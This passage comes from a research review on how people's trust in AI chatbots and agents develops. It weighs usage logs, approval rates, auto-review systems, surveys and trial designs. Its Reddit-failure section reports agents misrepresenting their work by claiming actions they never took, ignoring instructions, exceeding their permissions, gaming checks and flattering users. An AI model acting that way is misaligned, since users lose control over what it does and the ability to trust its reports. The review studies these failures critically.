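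One reply is that continued use is not the same as trust. Sal, one of the study's participants, relied on a chatbot that he said he did not trust. His case counts against the view that people use only what they trust, but it isn't evidence about how trust develops in people who have some. Rhonda may also have lost trust in her chatbot, since she might go on asking it for health advice but never again leave a presentation to it the night before a meeting. To find out, the researchers would have needed to measure her trust in it for each kind of task, before and after the failure.

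This reply has limits. Muir and her successors studied trust largely because they expected it to explain when operators use a machine and when they take over. If a sense of capability predicts use better than trust does, their theory is less useful, even if it describes trust correctly. Sal's account may also be incomplete. He worked with the figure for some time before he noticed it was invented, so he had relied on the chatbot more than "never had it" suggests.

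Trust may still play a part in the trade-off these users describe. Teddy said that a small chance of error was "worth the risk" if a mistake would have little impact. That is close to the rule for when a check is worth making, which depends on the user's own estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong. A sense of capability could explain why people accept a given risk, while trust still affects how large they think the risk is.

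The choice of participants limits the second conclusion more severely. Everyone in the main study was a daily user, which excluded people who had tried a chatbot, met a bad error and given up. Even if serious errors drove away nine in ten new users, the researchers would have interviewed only those who stayed. The study can show that some people continue after consequential failures, which is enough to refute the claim that everyone needs a reliable system, but it can't show how often failures end use or whether those who stayed had felt more capable from the start than those who left.

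The evidence for the early surges also depends partly on memory. The researchers did not observe the first weeks, because they met participants who already used AI every day and asked them to look back. People who now credit AI with a new career may remember their first impressions as more dramatic than they were. The study did not measure predictability, dependability or faith, so it does not directly test the order of Muir's stages, which experiments had already called into question.

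Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and unrepresentative, that interviews can't establish causes and that some of the gains may be illusory. Their proposal is still worth testing. Researchers could recruit people before they start using an assistant, keep in touch with those who quit, and separately measure trust, sense of capability and usage after each error. If people who felt more capable kept using the assistant however far their trust had fallen, the ethnography's main claim would have much stronger support.

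### Dropout, updates and repeated questions

Longer studies lose participants, and the people who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 people start a study, half rating their trust at 6 and half at 4, for an average of 5. If 10 of the trusting half and 40 of the doubtful half drop out, the average among the rest is 5.6, although nobody's trust has changed. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a panel of Americans who answered questions about trust and delegation about every two months, in six waves. The panel shrank by 57%, from 1,007 people to 434.

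Ehrhardt compares each person's ratings with that person's own average, which avoids the false rise in this example. The comparison still can't show what happened to the trust of people who left. Participants also answered questions about their "favorite" AI, so someone who became disillusioned with one product could switch to another and report high trust in the new one. Reported trust might then stay high while trust in each product fell.

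Even if users stay with one product, the system behind it may soon change. If they rate it as more reliable after six months, they may have learned to use it better, become less critical or received a better model. An update can also affect trust without improving anything, since Pareek and colleagues raised trust just by announcing one. Studies lasting a few days largely avoid this problem. In longer studies, researchers can record which version each person used and question some new users at every wave. If later newcomers rate the system more highly than earlier ones did, experience alone probably doesn't explain the rise in long-term users' ratings.

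Asking people about their trust can also change it. In the essay study, 19.2% of participants said that the repeated ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. The screen also displayed each person's previous rating, which may have encouraged them to repeat it and made trust look more stable than it was. In the survey on false statements, some respondents had not known that chatbots make things up, and they lost trust while answering. After seeing an example, one wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". A study that questioned these respondents again a month later would be following people whose trust had already been changed by its first survey.

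Few of these studies involve agents that act. Pochampally and colleagues note that most research on trust in AI examines systems that recommend or inform. One reason is that a study takes months to run and more months to publish, so it describes an earlier generation of products. Agents were not yet widespread when Beacock and colleagues did their interviews. Studying agents is also ethically difficult, because an agent with access to a participant's real email can harm her and the people she writes to.

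Findings about chatbots may not apply to agents that act on their own. When Rhonda's chatbot failed, she had ten hours to make the presentation herself. If an agent had sent the investors the wrong figures, she could not have fixed the mistake by redoing the work, and these studies do not show whether she would have stayed enthusiastic after that.

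## Usage records from deployed agents

A company that runs an agent can log every prompt its users approve, every plan they reject and every time they interrupt. These logs cover far more people than a panel study, and the people are doing real work. Nobody asks them about trust, so a researcher's questions can't influence them, but this also means the logs record only whether they relied on the agent, not whether they trusted it. If the manager's assistant kept such a log, her April email would probably appear in it as a completed action that she neither refused nor interrupted.

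### Anthropic's February 2026 study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, the interface other companies use to build Claude into their own products. In Claude Code, the company can follow a session from start to finish. The API data is a sample of 998,481 actions taken by agents, which Anthropic sees one at a time and can't reliably link into sessions.

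To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the underlying conversations. Claude labelled them, for instance by how complex the task was and whether a person seemed to be involved, and the system grouped similar cases and discarded groups that were too small. So nobody can check most of the labels against the original text. The running times don't depend on these labels because the software measures them directly.

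For Claude Code, the study reports three main trends:

- Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.
- Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.
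- The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

The third trend is based on the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January.

Anthropic sees "a steady accumulation of trust" in the rise of auto-approval. It argues that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by watching it and stepping in when necessary. On the API, people also seemed to be involved in a smaller share of the actions in complex tasks (67%) than in very simple ones (87%), perhaps because complex tasks would need so many approvals.

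More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Interrupting is also the only way to stop the agent in the middle of a turn once a user has turned off approval prompts.

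The switch to auto-approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions, though. Suppose auto-approval went from 20% to 40% of turns, and users interrupted at one fixed rate with it and another without it. For the overall rate to go from 5% to 9%, they would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approval and only 1% without. A gap that large is possible but unlikely. Anthropic suggests that interruptions also rise because experienced users take on harder tasks that need more human input.

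### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but it can't be inferred from the approval rate without knowing how many requests were harmful. The table compares three invented supervisors who each answer 10,000 prompts.

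| Supervisor | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with many harmful requests | 300 | 270 | 30 | 97% | 30 |
| Careless, with many harmful requests | 300 | 9 | 291 | 97% | 291 |
| Careful, with few harmful requests | 10 | 9 | 291 | 97% | 1 |

The careless supervisor refuses 3% of requests at random. The careful supervisor in the last row catches nine of the ten harmful requests and refuses 291 harmless ones for other reasons, such as preferring to run a command herself. The two refuse exactly the same mix of requests and differ only in how many harmful requests they approve, so no one could tell them apart by examining their refusals. The planted command in the tester experiment is therefore much better evidence of careless approval than the 97% approval rate.

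Automatic reviewers also approve nearly everything, even though they can't get tired or bored. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. It reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent can work freely, and it approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's own staff. A similar reviewer for the programming tool Cursor approves about 96% of the actions it reviews, according to *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak).

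A reviewer can approve almost everything and still catch most problems. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but it stopped 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

Approval rates also depend on which actions trigger a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Such rules remove routine requests from the count, which should lower the approval rate for the rest. But people who would approve anything may turn prompts off altogether, which removes their approvals from the count too. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The rise from 93% to 97% could therefore reflect a change in who still sees prompts, or in which actions trigger them, without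 any change in how carefully people read them.

Users respond very differently when Claude Code presents a plan for approval. They reject 39% of plans, so they read and judge some of what the agent shows them. Users are more likely to have an opinion on a plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Rejecting a plan usually takes little effort, and may just mean asking for a different version. The people who work with plans may also be more careful than average. The 39% rejection rate is therefore evidence against the idea that users approve whatever appears on the screen, but it doesn't establish that they would stop a dangerous command.

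### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's August article also compares harm under manual approval and auto mode. The company used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm grade of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

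Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is observational, and users chose how to supervise. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, sessions with manual approval will include more of the work in which a mistake can reach grade 7, even if manual approval is the better safeguard for that work. These sessions may also include unreviewed actions that a user's own rule allowed automatically.

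The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 24 in each contained serious unintended harm. If the safety system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including those 24 in each mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if the system also flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous action. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged or what share of each mode's sessions they made up, so readers can't rule this out.

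The result agrees with the tester experiment, in which people and auto mode judged the same commands. Together they make it likely that auto mode stops more dangerous actions than a typical user does. They don't show that a particular user would be safer after switching to auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the switch as "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

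### When working without prompts stops being a choice

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an opt-in research preview for Team plans. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it, and Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other apps on the same three plans. Cursor has also made its automatic reviewer the default for new users.

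A default can greatly change behaviour without changing anyone's trust. Suppose that 25 of 100 users would turn prompts off if they were on by default, and 10 would turn prompts on if they were off by default. The other 65 keep whatever setting they are given. Switching the default from on to off would then raise the share of users who work without prompts from 25% to 90%, with no change in their attitudes.

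The February figures come from a time when Claude Code asked about every action unless the user changed a setting. Users had to turn these prompts off deliberately, so doing so was at least some evidence about them. But new users may not have known about the setting, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise from 20% to 40% may reflect people adjusting the product to their existing preferences.

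Since August, a user on one of these plans who works without approval prompts may never have chosen to do so. Users who depart from the default are more informative, whether they go back to manual approval or turn off the automatic checks as well, though even they may be following an employer's policy. A researcher who compared auto-approval in July and September without allowing for the new default would find a very large increase in apparent trust. However, because the default changed on different dates for different plans, the change could serve as a natural experiment.

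### Public logs of coding sessions

Outside researchers can't normally inspect a company's logs, but some programmers publish their own. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from 589 people who had chosen to store their conversations with coding agents alongside their public code. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the table compares these with Anthropic's figures.

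| Measure | Anthropic, to early 2026 | SWE-chat, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in a thousand | Over 45 minutes at its January peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | 4.5% |
| Turns in which the agent stops to ask a question | More than the user interrupts | About 3% |

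In both sources, most turns are short and a very few are long. But Anthropic found that Claude paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. The programmers in the Baumann study were early adopters of a new logging tool, and 16% of the sessions came from the tool maker's own project, so the results may differ because the users and tasks did.

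In SWE-chat, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. An AI model assigned these labels and matched human judgement on 79% of test cases, so the exact figure is uncertain, but an interruption count clearly misses most of the supervision. Many interruptions come just after the agent finishes a plan. The step that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all the agent's actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption, which fits the high rejection rate for plans.

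Over the same months, users let agents write much more of the code. In February, fewer than 20% of sessions had the agent writing over 99% of the code that users kept. By late summer, more than 50% did. Users interrupted and corrected the agents about as often as before, which fits poorly with the prediction that higher trust means less checking, unless they delegated more for reasons other than trust. The number of projects also more than tripled between April and September, so newcomers may have hidden a change among the earlier users.

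Frequent correction doesn't guarantee careful checking either. Sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and the agent shared the writing. An automatic scanner counted the weaknesses, and the projects may have differed in other ways. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that developers in 11,579 Cursor and GitHub Copilot sessions actively managed the agent but also left it some of the work of understanding and validating code.

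### Trust, convenience, better models or departing users

Users who repeatedly see an agent succeed may turn off approval prompts because they have come to trust it. The gradual rise in auto-approval fits this reading, and some users describe their own behaviour that way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.8% of surveyed software practitioners said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably.

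But prompts are also a nuisance. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that stopping to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, 80 of which involved auto-approval. Those users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Trębacz and colleagues likewise attribute unrestricted use of Codex to frustration.

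The permission rules that users write for Claude Code seem to reflect convenience more than considered trust. Only 5% of command-line users had a rule that allowed every shell command, but another 43% had a nominally narrower rule, such as one that allowed any command starting with "python". Anthropic points out that the two are practically equivalent, because a Python program can do almost anything. Some of these users presumably wanted to stop one repetitive prompt and did not realise how much they had permitted, in which case their settings would overstate how much they trusted the agent.

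Better models could produce the same trends even if users had a fixed standard for when to let an agent work alone. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause, because the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. The smooth growth partly supports this, but a seven-day average smooths out jumps, and Anthropic also improved the product between releases.

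Some of the apparent effect of experience may also be an effect of the date. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. They could reach 750 sessions only months later, when the agent had improved, but the users with 10 sessions include people who joined in September and then stopped using the agent.

Users who reached 750 sessions were also unusual, because they must have averaged about five a day in the five months between the sign-up date and the study's publication. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve and 800 never do. If 150 of the first group and 225 of the second reach 750 sessions, auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% although no individual has changed. Anthropic does not report whether auto-approval still rises among the same people tracked from their first session to their 750th.

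Dissatisfied users probably leave at different rates. Anthropic's study of expertise found that when a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. People who give up on a session often seem more likely to give up on the product, though the two aren't the same. SWE-chat omits sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent did. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 20% of the total and all counted as complete failures, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

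Users say they turn approval prompts off for convenience, so that explanation has the most direct support. It explains the rise in interruptions less well, because someone who only wanted fewer disruptions would have little reason to keep stepping in. Trust in the agent's routine work, combined with doubt about its judgement on harder tasks, would explain both the rise in auto-approval and the rise in interruptions. Much of the rise in auto-approval could also have come from users leaving and models improving, without any role for convenience or trust.

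### Records from agents that do other work

Almost all of this evidence comes from programming, which is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run the code, compare versions and restore an old one. Anthropic's API sample is broader, but software engineering accounts for nearly half of its actions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Many of the people who let these agents act freely therefore risked little, and people whose agents write to clients may behave differently.

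The main usage record from outside coding comes from Comet, a Perplexity web browser with an agent that can shop, edit documents and send email. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions between July and October 2025. Personal matters made up 55% of the requests to the agent. Over time, requests shifted from travel and entertainment towards productivity, learning and careers.

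The mix of users changed during that shift, so it may not mean that people came to trust the agent with their work after trying it on a film or a holiday. People who got access on the first day made nine times as many requests to the agent as people who got it when Comet opened to everyone in October. The first group were customers on a $200-a-month plan and selected people from a waiting list, and they had 15 weeks to use the agent instead of three. University students got access in September, which could by itself have increased the share of requests about learning.

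Yang and colleagues measured who used the agent, how often and for what. These measures can't show whether anyone read emails before the agent sent them. Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Researchers can't yet test this expectation with the published records, because they include approvals and interruptions for coding agents but not for agents that draft contracts or manage money.

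## Surveys and users' accounts of failures

Few usage records cover agents that manage money or help with health, so researchers mostly have to ask people what they would delegate in those areas. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 short task descriptions, five for each of nine areas of life. Each person evaluated one randomly chosen task from every area, for a total of 2,601 evaluations.

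### What people would delegate

Respondents had to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely, and then answer the question "how much of the task would you want it to do?" They answered "a lot" or "the entire amount" in 41% of cases, and "none" or "a little" in 34%. Only 15% of answers were "the entire amount".

| Area | Example tasks | Average answer, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount) |
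|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights; tracking a lost bag | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages; scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Making flashcards; practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes; checking for gas leaks | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Analysing accounts; cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Reviewing job applicants; preparing expense claims | 1.96 |
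| Physical health | Interpreting symptoms; managing medication | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories; editing video | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Journaling; finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

Answers about personal finance were more divided than their average suggests. In about 17% of them, people would hand the AI the entire task, and in 19% they would hand over none of it. For communication, people would hand over everything in a quarter of answers. This does not necessarily conflict with how students reacted when OpenClaw sent an email without a preview, because the survey's task was to draft messages and its description did not mention sending them. Each task had fewer than 60 answers on average, so the survey's comparisons between areas of life are more reliable than those between individual tasks.

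Wheeler and colleagues also asked, "How much do you trust an AI agent to complete this task for you?", and asked the same about a human worker and a human-AI team. On a 1-to-5 scale, trust averaged 3.02 for the agent, 3.41 for the worker and 3.43 for the team. Respondents therefore trusted the team about 0.4 points more than the agent alone, but hardly more than the worker alone. The questions did not specify who the worker was or how the team would divide the task, so some respondents may have compared a chatbot they knew well with an ideal professional.

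Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted it to do. Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation, after adjusting for the area of life, the respondent's background and other attitudes. Trust was 0.84 points lower for mental health than for learning, which by this estimate would account for about 0.4 of the 0.75-point difference in desired automation between the two areas in the table.

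People also wanted more automation if they wanted the AI to lead, had already used AI for the same task, or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Privacy concerns were highest for mental health and personal finance, but once the analysis included the other factors, these concerns did not predict how much automation people wanted.

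Respondents were judging imaginary agents. Each person rated trust and automation within minutes, so general enthusiasm for the idea could have raised both ratings. Most of the sample (62%) also reported a positive attitude towards AI. Respondents answered one useful question about how far the agent would serve the provider's business goals instead of the user's needs. This is close to what Gabriel and colleagues call alignment trust, but the analysis of automation preferences did not include the question.

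### Letting the AI do the work but keeping the final say

Respondents who wanted any automation then described how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted the AI to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this arrangement bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps authority over important decisions. It is close to level 4 in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scheme, at which the user approves consequential actions.

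People's ratings of how much collaboration a task needed did not predict how much of it they wanted the AI to do. This supports the idea that who does the work and who is in charge are separate questions. For example, someone may want an agent to do nearly all the work of planning a trip and still want to be consulted throughout.

It is less clear how many people insist on the final say. People explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the written answers. But the question didn't mention oversight, so many others may have taken it for granted, and people may not think of asking for a preview until an agent has acted without one. Asking every respondent who should make the final decision would measure this better than counting those who brought it up.

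### Use and trust among programmers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its users every year about their use of AI tools and their trust in them. According to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Trust fell between 2024 and 2025, according to its *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), Stack Overflow asked respondents how much they trusted the accuracy of the output from AI tools in their development workflow. About 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it.

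Within a single year, however, people who used AI more also trusted it more. In 2025, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. These numbers and the overall figure imply that about 12% of everyone else did. Trust may lead people to use AI more, or use may build trust. In either case, average trust could still fall as use spread, because people can also take up a tool to save time or because their employer expects it.

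The newest edition seems to show a dramatic reversal. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before. But the question had changed to "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents", and so had the possible answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
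| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI | 0.5% |

A programmer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose the first answer in 2026 without having changed her mind. That answer hardly describes trust in the sense used here, because a user who can easily verify the output is not very vulnerable to its mistakes. The jump from 31% to 87% therefore says almost nothing about whether trust rose. (The earlier figure is also slightly off, since the 2025 edition itself gave 33%.)

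Programmers' use of AI fits this conditional trust. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Daily users were again more likely to have a favourable attitude (71%) than respondents as a whole (62%).

The 2026 figures for AI use are not directly comparable with earlier ones either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the 2026 survey also reworded the question about use, and that respondents choose to take part, so they may not represent programmers in general.

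Fewer surveys compare agents with other AI. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 business decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said that agents played some part in their organisation's decisions. About 66% trusted agentic AI, compared with roughly three-quarters who trusted generative AI. This gap fits the prediction about autonomy, but it could also arise because agents are newer and less familiar.

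### Trust in answers and worry about AI

Two Quinnipiac University polls of American adults (2026) provide the best evidence for comparing answers to the same trust question over time. Both asked how much of the time people thought they could "trust the information generated by AI". The share who answered "almost all" or "most" of the time was 22% in April 2025 and 21% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The pollsters changed some of the other activities listed in the question about AI use, which may have slightly affected that figure, but the share who said they never used AI also fell, from 33% to 27%.

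Worry about AI rose while trust in its answers stayed flat. The share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Someone can believe a chatbot's answers and still fear for her job, or find the answers useless without being worried about AI. A researcher who used the question about harm to measure trust would therefore wrongly conclude that trust had dropped sharply.

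Each poll used a different sample of people, so the results can't show whether the new users were the ones who trusted AI. The polls also measured trust in information, and a person who trusts an AI's answer about train times might not let an agent buy the ticket.

### What users report going wrong

Surveys like these can estimate how common an attitude is, but they don't explain how delegation goes wrong. To study users' own accounts, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts for *Babysitting AI Agents*. The posts came from eight communities about AI tools and agents and were written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect or want, and excluded those in which it simply couldn't solve a coding problem.

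The researchers built a first list of categories from 120 posts, then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups. A model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Judged against human labels, the model was usually right when it reported a failure (average precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures that people had labelled (average recall 0.66).

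| Group | Share of reported failures | Most common category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions the agent never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%) |
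| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than the evidence allows (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The group has one category |
| Passing a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% | The group has one category |

Users complained more often about agents asking too little than asking too much. Agents took consequential actions without permission in 4.2% of the failures and asked when they should have gone ahead in 1.2%. Over the 18 months, the share of failures that involved instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share involving wasted time and resources grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and that users gave them longer tasks.

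These percentages are shares of the failures reported on Reddit, not failure rates. Nobody knows how many tasks the posters delegated without incident, and people post about what annoys or alarms them. The counts can also mislead about which failures are common. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users of agents each read descriptions of five of the 23 categories and said which they had experienced. Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the Reddit failures, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Across all 23 categories, the Reddit ranking had essentially no correlation (0.03) with how many participants had experienced each failure.

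Asking participants to recall failures was no more reliable. Before they saw any examples, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of this kind, and their stories covered 14 of the 23 categories. The prompted figures may also miss failures, because people can report only what they noticed. For example, only one of 14 participants reported an exposure of information, but a leak can easily go unnoticed. Participants also expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (correlation −0.61).

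### Two agents that went too far

One Reddit user wanted an agent only to recommend changes to a piece of work, but it started rewriting sections. The manager's April email went wrong in a similar way, because there too the assistant moved from helping with the work to doing it.

In the follow-up study, a programmer said an agent had made changes beyond the narrow fix they wanted. The programmer compared the old and new versions to find everything the agent had changed, discarded all of it and made the fix by hand. The programmer still rated the failure only "slightly serious" and was "somewhat likely" to delegate again.

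Both accounts are short and give only the user's side. Without the original instructions and a log of the agent's actions, an outsider can't judge whether the agent crossed a clear limit or the user had never stated one. Still, the accounts show how an agent can exceed its role while doing the kind of work it was meant to do, which is hard to learn from a trust score.

### What users did afterwards

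The programmer kept using agents, but began to state the limits of each task explicitly and to inspect the changes before accepting them instead of relying on the agent's summary. Other participants also tended to match the remedy to the failure, proposing tighter permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority and more manual checking when it had misrepresented its work. This is some evidence against the prediction that users trust or distrust a system as a whole, since a user who had lost trust in the whole agent would have less reason to tailor the remedy to the failure. However, the study measured willingness to delegate, not trust in each kind of task.

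Participants who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious on a five-point scale than those who only thought it plausible, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate afterwards. Experience may teach people that a failure is manageable. But the study recruited people who still used agents often, so, like Beacock and colleagues' ethnography, it missed anyone who had quit after a severe failure. Those with experience may also have been picturing a milder incident than the one in the scenario.

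Among participants who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions (36% of the measures they described). Those who had only imagined the failure were more inclined to restrict the agent's permissions. Rewriting an instruction is easy and keeps the agent useful, but it works only if the agent follows the new instruction, whereas removing its permission to send email, for example, works regardless. Ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common failure in the Reddit posts.

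## How to test a theory of trust in real deployments

Researchers often propose accounts of trustworthy AI without testing them. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from two AI ethics conferences and found 43 that helped to define, measure or explain trustworthiness. Of these, 34 gave no explicit verification (objective evidence that a system meets a stated requirement) or validation (confirmation that it does so under real conditions of use). The other nine did some checking, but in controlled settings.

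The review was about trustworthiness, not trust, and about a third of the 43 papers made normative arguments, which may be impossible to confirm with field data. The review therefore doesn't show that four in five theories of trust are untested. But research on trust has a similar gap. Most experiments measured trust in short sessions with little at stake, and the records of real use did not include measures of trust.

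### What validation requires

A theory of trust needs a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as "After three weeks, users whose agent acts without asking will trust it at least half a point less than users whose agent asks first." Researchers can write this prediction down before they collect any data. A vaguer prediction, such as "Users adjust their trust with experience," is compatible with almost any result.

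Researchers also need to measure trust, behaviour and system performance separately. If they infer trust from how often users approve an agent's actions, the prediction that higher trust means less checking is nearly true by definition. If they infer the agent's performance from user satisfaction, they can't tell whether anyone trusts it too much. Mehrotra and colleagues found that research in their field often confuses measures of trust with measures of trustworthiness. In a field study, a short questionnaire can measure trust, logs can record behaviour, and graders who don't know what the user thought can score the agent's work.

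Finally, the result has to hold in a new setting, and the trust equations that Dekarske and colleagues tested mostly did not. A theory that works for coding agents should therefore also predict trust in, say, an email agent before anyone treats it as a general theory.

### Randomising how much the agent does alone

The most direct way to test a claim about autonomy is to randomly assign volunteers to an agent that asks before acting or one that acts without asking. Ordinary usage records are harder to interpret because users who already trust the agent may choose the more autonomous setting. With random assignment, a later difference in trust must come from the autonomy or from something that accompanied it, such as faster work.

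People may refuse their assignment, though. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began a trial in which software developers listed tasks from their own projects and were randomly assigned to do each one with or without access to AI. METR (2026) reports that a growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It concluded that its results were an unreliable guide to how much AI sped up the work.

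A trial of autonomy could lose people in the same way. Users who have let an agent work alone for months may refuse to go back to approving every step, and they are probably the users who trust it most. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or assigning each person to one condition for all their tasks. Assigning people this way stops them from withholding particular tasks, but gives them more reason not to take part at all. It helps to choose conditions that most users can tolerate and to ask for consent to all of them before random assignment.

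Researchers can also run *micro-randomised trials*, which randomly assign each person a condition many times instead of once at the start. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students in a psychotherapy class practised with a simulation, and the system randomly assigned one of four follow-up activities after every session. An email agent could likewise ask before acting on some days, chosen at random, and act alone on others. Each user would then serve as their own comparison, so the trial would need fewer participants.

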